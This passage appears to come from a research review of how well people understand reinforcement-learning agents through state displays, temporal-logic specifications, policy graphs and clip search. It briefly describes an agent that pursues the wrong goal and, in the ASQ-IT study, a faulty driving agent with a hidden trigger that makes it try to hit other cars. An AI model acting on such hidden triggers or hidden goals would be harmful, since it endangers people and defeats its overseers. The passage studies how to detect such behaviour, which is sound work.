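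The group with feedback was right 67% of the time, the group without feedback 66%, and the group that drew no paths 62%. These differences were not significant. The overall average of 65% is not directly comparable with the earlier 45%, because this test had only two answers and guessing would give 50%. A participant could complete the exercise and still approve a bad specification, because three winning paths do not prove that every path wins.

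### Misreading temporal logic

Some errors come from misunderstanding the logic itself. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) surveyed students on a logic course and 29 researchers who had used linear temporal logic before, and catalogued their misconceptions. In the main surveys, 15% to 24% of translations from formulas into English were wrong, depending on the group, as were 28% to 47% of translations from English into formulas.

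Errors in writing formulas matter for reward machines because software builds the machine from whatever the designer wrote. A common mistake was to leave out an "always" or an "eventually". If a designer left out the first "eventually" in the coffee task, the formula would be

$$\text{coffee} \land \Diamond\,\text{office}$$

This requires the agent to pick up the coffee at the first step, which is impossible from (2,1). Similarly, without its "always", the rule about staying in the shed at night would apply only to the first step of the run.

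Another common mistake concerned "until". In linear temporal logic, "$x$ until $y$" means that $y$ must eventually happen, but half of the students in one survey and nine of the 11 in another showed signs of thinking that $y$ need never happen. Someone with this misconception would think "stay out of the office until you have coffee" allows an agent to stay out forever without getting coffee.

### Is a state name easier to understand?

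A defender of state displays could reply that reading one named state is much easier than checking a formula, because a viewer who sees "deliver the coffee" during a run does not need to know any logic or consider every possible plan.

This is a good reply about task status. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' data on how well people judge whether a single sequence of events satisfies a formula. Those participants did better than the people who judged whole specifications in the capture-the-flag test. The comparison is loose, though, because they had training in logic and only two answers to choose from.

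Predicting behaviour from a state name is harder. In the capture-the-flag test, English wording did not make people significantly better at working out which plans a specification allowed. Someone who reads "deliver the coffee" also has to work out what the agent might do in that state. They may imagine one sensible route to the office and overlook the one past the stairwell, much as participants in the test may have stopped at the first winning plan. No experiment has tested whether people who see a state display make this mistake.

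### Messages about the current subtask

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) comes closest to testing a live subgoal display. Participants worked with an agent in Overcooked-AI, a cooking game used to study teamwork. The upper level of the agent's hierarchical policy selected one of 12 subtasks at each step, and the software turned some of these choices into messages such as "I want to put onion in pot". Fourteen people read the messages, 10 heard them, and 14 received none. Each person played four 80-second rounds.

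The messages did not significantly improve scores. People without them scored 125 points on average, and people with them scored 114. The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Judging by the reported averages and spreads, a 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4. Scores rose fastest from round to round in the audio group and slowest in the group without messages, but this difference was not significant either.

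These messages reported the subgoal the agent was pursuing, which an automaton state often cannot do. But the upper level could choose a new subgoal at any step, and pilot participants found a continuous display of its choices overwhelming. The researchers therefore restricted messages to relevant moments, such as when the person was blocking the agent's way, and left at least six seconds between them. Still, the agent sometimes switched subtasks partway through, and its actions no longer matched the last message. An automaton state would change less often, but it would not show that the agent had switched subtasks.

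The result is also weak evidence about understanding. The researchers measured the team's score, and most participants were experienced gamers who may have been able to see what the agent was doing. Several people in the text group did not notice the messages until later rounds.

*A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (2021) tested explanations that used stages much like those of the DoorKey reward machine. Sixty people saw images of a grid agent getting a key, passing through a door and reaching a goal. The aim was to find out whether they could understand how the agent got from its current state to the goal. The images showed the agent's surroundings at each stage, so they contained much more information than a state name.

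Even a correct account of an agent's goals may not increase people's confidence in it. *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies agents whose goals, beliefs and preferences are explicit parts of their program. One example is an agent that can get coffee from a kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop. When asked why it fetched its staff card, the agent gives six reasons: one goal (getting coffee from the kitchen), three beliefs (for example, that the colleague is out) and two preferences (for example, for the kitchen over the shop). The name of an automaton state would at most give the goal.

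Winikoff analysed responses from 104 people who had read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, a second received shorter ones explaining why the system took one action instead of another, and a third received none. Neither kind of explanation significantly increased trust compared with no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people given full explanations were less convinced that the system had done the right thing than people given none. Winikoff suggests that the explanations may have been too long or complex. The questions were about trust and perceived understanding, so the study does not show whether the explanations helped people predict what the systems would do.

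### Objective measures

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor substitute for testing what they can do with it. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) propose asking people to predict the agent's next action, next subgoal or final goal. The coffee map can illustrate a difficulty with each measure.

| What people predict | Example | Difficulty |
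|---|---|---|
| Next action | Which way will the agent move from (2,1)? | Left and down are equally good, so even someone who understands the agent may guess wrong |
| Next subgoal | Will it get the coffee or the mail first? | There may be no record of the subgoal the agent is pursuing |
| Final goal | Which of four tasks did it learn? | The explanation may give away the answer |

Predictions of an agent's next action are easy to score, but an agent may take thousands of actions in a run, and knowing the next one may not reveal much about its longer-term behaviour. Predicting the subgoal suits longer runs better, but Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to determine an agent's "true" subgoal and suggest that researchers may have to label subgoals by hand.

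Researchers could use the upper level's choice if the policy is hierarchical, but if it is flat, they could ask people to predict the next event and check the answers against the trace.

Gyevnar and Towers also suggest asking people which change to the situation would make the agent act differently. On the coffee map, people might be asked whether moving the coffee would change the agent's route. This would test whether they understood what the agent was responding to, since they might predict its next move correctly without understanding this. For people who work alongside an agent, the proposed measures include the team's score and how often the person and the agent get in each other's way.

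### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) applied one of these measures in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man* with different rewards, so that one learned to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life as quickly as possible. One hundred people tried to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour at a given moment. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

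| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent after a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map for its next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the sentences almost as well as the videos, but they were right far more often with the videos. When people were "very confident" in an answer, they were right 21% of the time with a sentence and 60% of the time with a video.

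People who saw the reward forecasts did better than guessing mainly because of one agent, which tried to lose a life. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus sign. They identified it about half the time and did little better than chance on the other three.

A reward-machine display would make this test too easy, because people could read the task from a state name such as "eat the remaining dots" and answer correctly without learning anything about the policy. A better test would include agents that do not pursue the goal their display shows, such as the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, and measure whether people could tell them from agents that do.

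Information from inside the agent can sometimes expose a flaw of this sort. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), some participants saw saliency maps, some saw bars breaking down the agent's expected rewards, and some saw both. The agent had become "paranoid" because its training method learned from its exploratory moves. Only eight participants noticed this, but all eight had seen the reward bars. A reward machine's state could not have provided the information in those bars.

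### Graphs of the policy's behaviour

An abstract policy graph describes what a trained agent does. It groups situations that the agent appears to treat alike and shows how the agent moves from one group to another. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method that builds the graph as follows:

1. Take recorded steps, discard any on which the current policy would act differently, and group the remaining situations by the agent's action.
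2. For each group, measure how much each yes-or-no feature, such as "has coffee", affects the agent's estimate of future reward.
3. Split the group with the most important feature into situations with that feature and situations without it. Repeat until no feature matters much in any group.
4. Count how often a step from one group leads to each of the others.

For a feature $f$, the importance in step 2 is the size of

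$$I_f = (q_0 - q_1)\sqrt{p_0\,p_1}$$

Here $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the average estimated values without and with the feature, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of situations without and with it.

Take the seven-step coffee run with a discount factor of 0.9, and suppose that "has coffee" is the only feature. The agent moves left five times, twice without coffee and three times with it. The average values are 0.56 and 0.81, so the importance is about $0.25 \times \sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6} \approx 0.12$. If the threshold is 0.1, the software splits this group. It also splits the two moves down, where the importance is 0.17. The finished graph has four groups and an end point:

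| Group | What comes next |
|---|---|
| Left, without coffee | Same group 50%; down, without coffee 50% |
| Down, without coffee | Left, with coffee 100% |
| Left, with coffee | Same group 67%; down, with coffee 33% |
| Down, with coffee | End 100% |

Unlike the reward machine, this graph describes behaviour between events. If an agent stepped left and right forever, the graph would show two groups that lead only to each other. Topin and Veloso suggest checking the graphs for such loops.

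However, the percentages are averages and can mislead. The graph gives a 25% chance that the agent's first three moves will all be to the left, but on this route the agent always goes down on the third move.

The groups also do not show what information the policy uses. The coffee agent with one fixed move per cell acts the same with or without coffee, yet it would produce the same graph. The software would still separate "with coffee" from "without coffee" because the expected reward differs.

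*ATA* (2025), short for Abstract-Train-Abstract, changes the training so that the finished policy is easier to summarise. It trains the agent on simplified situations, then groups them so that all the situations in a group lead to the same action. Someone who knows a situation's group can therefore predict the action more accurately. The resulting graphs matched the policies up to 26.63% better than the best earlier method's graphs, and the agents still earned competitive rewards.

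In a user study, the method improved people's predictions by 35.7% on average. It is unclear from the abstract whether this is a relative increase, which would raise an accuracy of 50% to about 68%, or a gain in percentage points, which would raise it to about 86%. Either would be a large improvement. But part of the method's advantage comes from training a more predictable agent, and that part would not help someone who needs to understand an agent already in use.

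### Searching for clips of behaviour

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people search recordings of an agent for the behaviour they want to see. Users choose from menus how a clip should start and end and what should stay the same or change in between. In a driving simulator, for example, a user can ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1, ends in lane 4 and is always behind another car.

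The software turns the query into a temporal-logic formula and then into an automaton. It reads the recording forwards until it finds the end of a matching clip, then runs a reversed automaton backwards from there to find the start. The method uses much the same theory as a reward machine, but it produces a video of the agent's behaviour. Someone studying the coffee agent could ask for clips that start beside the coffee and end far from it, with the agent never picking it up. An expert would first have to define "beside the coffee" and "far from it", because users can search only for conditions that the software can detect.

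The researchers first tested whether people without training in logic could use the system. After about ten minutes of instruction, 38 people answered six questions that required them to match queries with videos or descriptions. On four questions, about 90% of answers were right, compared with 25% for guessing. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring what had to happen in the middle of the clip. These results are much better than those for capture the flag, but the task was much easier because nobody had to consider every plan a formula allowed.

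In the second study, 13 graduate students had to find out what made a faulty agent change its behaviour. The agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, then started trying to hit other cars. The students watched two videos of this, proposed a trigger and then tried to check it. Eight used ASQ-IT, while five watched a fixed set of clips that an algorithm had picked as important.

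The average score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3 with ASQ-IT and fell from 2.0 to 1.4 with the fixed selection. By the end, four of the eight ASQ-IT users had identified the exact trigger, compared with one of the five students with the fixed selection. This is weak evidence that ASQ-IT leads to better answers, because the groups were small and the other students started with better guesses. It is more telling that six of the eight ASQ-IT users revised their first idea after testing it, and that four of those six improved their score. Students with the fixed selection complained that they could not find clips that would disprove their ideas.

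ASQ-IT could reveal this fault even if the agent's reward machine had no event for it, but only if a user searched for the right situation. It shows only clips that match the query, so a user who sees four crashes does not learn how often the agent avoids crashing.

### An experiment with an automaton state

A direct test of the fifth premise could use the coffee map. Participants would see the map, a description of the task and a still image from a run. One group would receive no explanation, a second would also see the automaton state, and a third would see the state and a summary of the agent's behaviour since the last event. The summary might read, "In the last ten steps, the agent moved ten times and ended where it began. One object has fallen over." Software would apply fixed rules to recorded positions and objects to write the summaries, so that nobody who knew the right answer could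 influence them. Rule status assessment could not replace the summary, because its statuses, like the automaton state, depend only on the trace.

The test needs cases where knowing the state is useful. At (−1,0), for example, the best move depends on whether the agent has coffee. If the image does not show whether it has coffee, people who are not shown the state would have to guess.

It also needs cases in which the automaton state is misleading. The agent could be loitering, stuck, taking a risky shortcut or pursuing the wrong goal. It could also have broken a vase, or the labels could be false. Where possible, each misleading run would have a matching ordinary run, with the agent in the same cell and automaton state, so that people could not use the state to tell the two apart.

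Participants would predict the next action, give the probability that the agent will bring about the named event within ten steps, and decide whether someone should intervene. To find the right answers, the researchers would let each run continue. They could score the probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between each prediction $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

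$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Suppose there are equal numbers of ordinary and misleading runs, and the event happens in all of the ordinary runs and none of the misleading ones. Someone who trusts the display and always answers 90% would score 0.01 on the ordinary runs and 0.81 on the misleading ones, for an average of 0.41. Someone who ignores the display and always answers 50% would score 0.25, so trusting the display would make predictions worse in this case.

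Misleading runs would probably be rarer in practice, so the researchers should report results for ordinary and misleading runs separately. If the display raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on ordinary runs and lowered it by 40 on misleading ones, it would improve overall accuracy only if fewer than one run in five was misleading. Even then, it might not be worth using if the misleading runs were the dangerous ones.

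The third group might do better because of the summary alone, so a fourth group that saw the summary without the state would show whether the state added anything. Repeating the test with short videos instead of still images would show whether either kind of explanation still helps when people can watch the agent move.

The experiment would have to be larger than most of those described here. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%, each group would need about 353 independent answers. But answers from the same person are not independent. If each participant answered 20 questions and the correlation between their answers was 0.1, each group would need $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$ times as many answers, which would take about 52 people per group, or 208 for all four groups. Detecting a difference on the misleading runs alone would take more people, since those runs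 would make up only part of the 20 questions.
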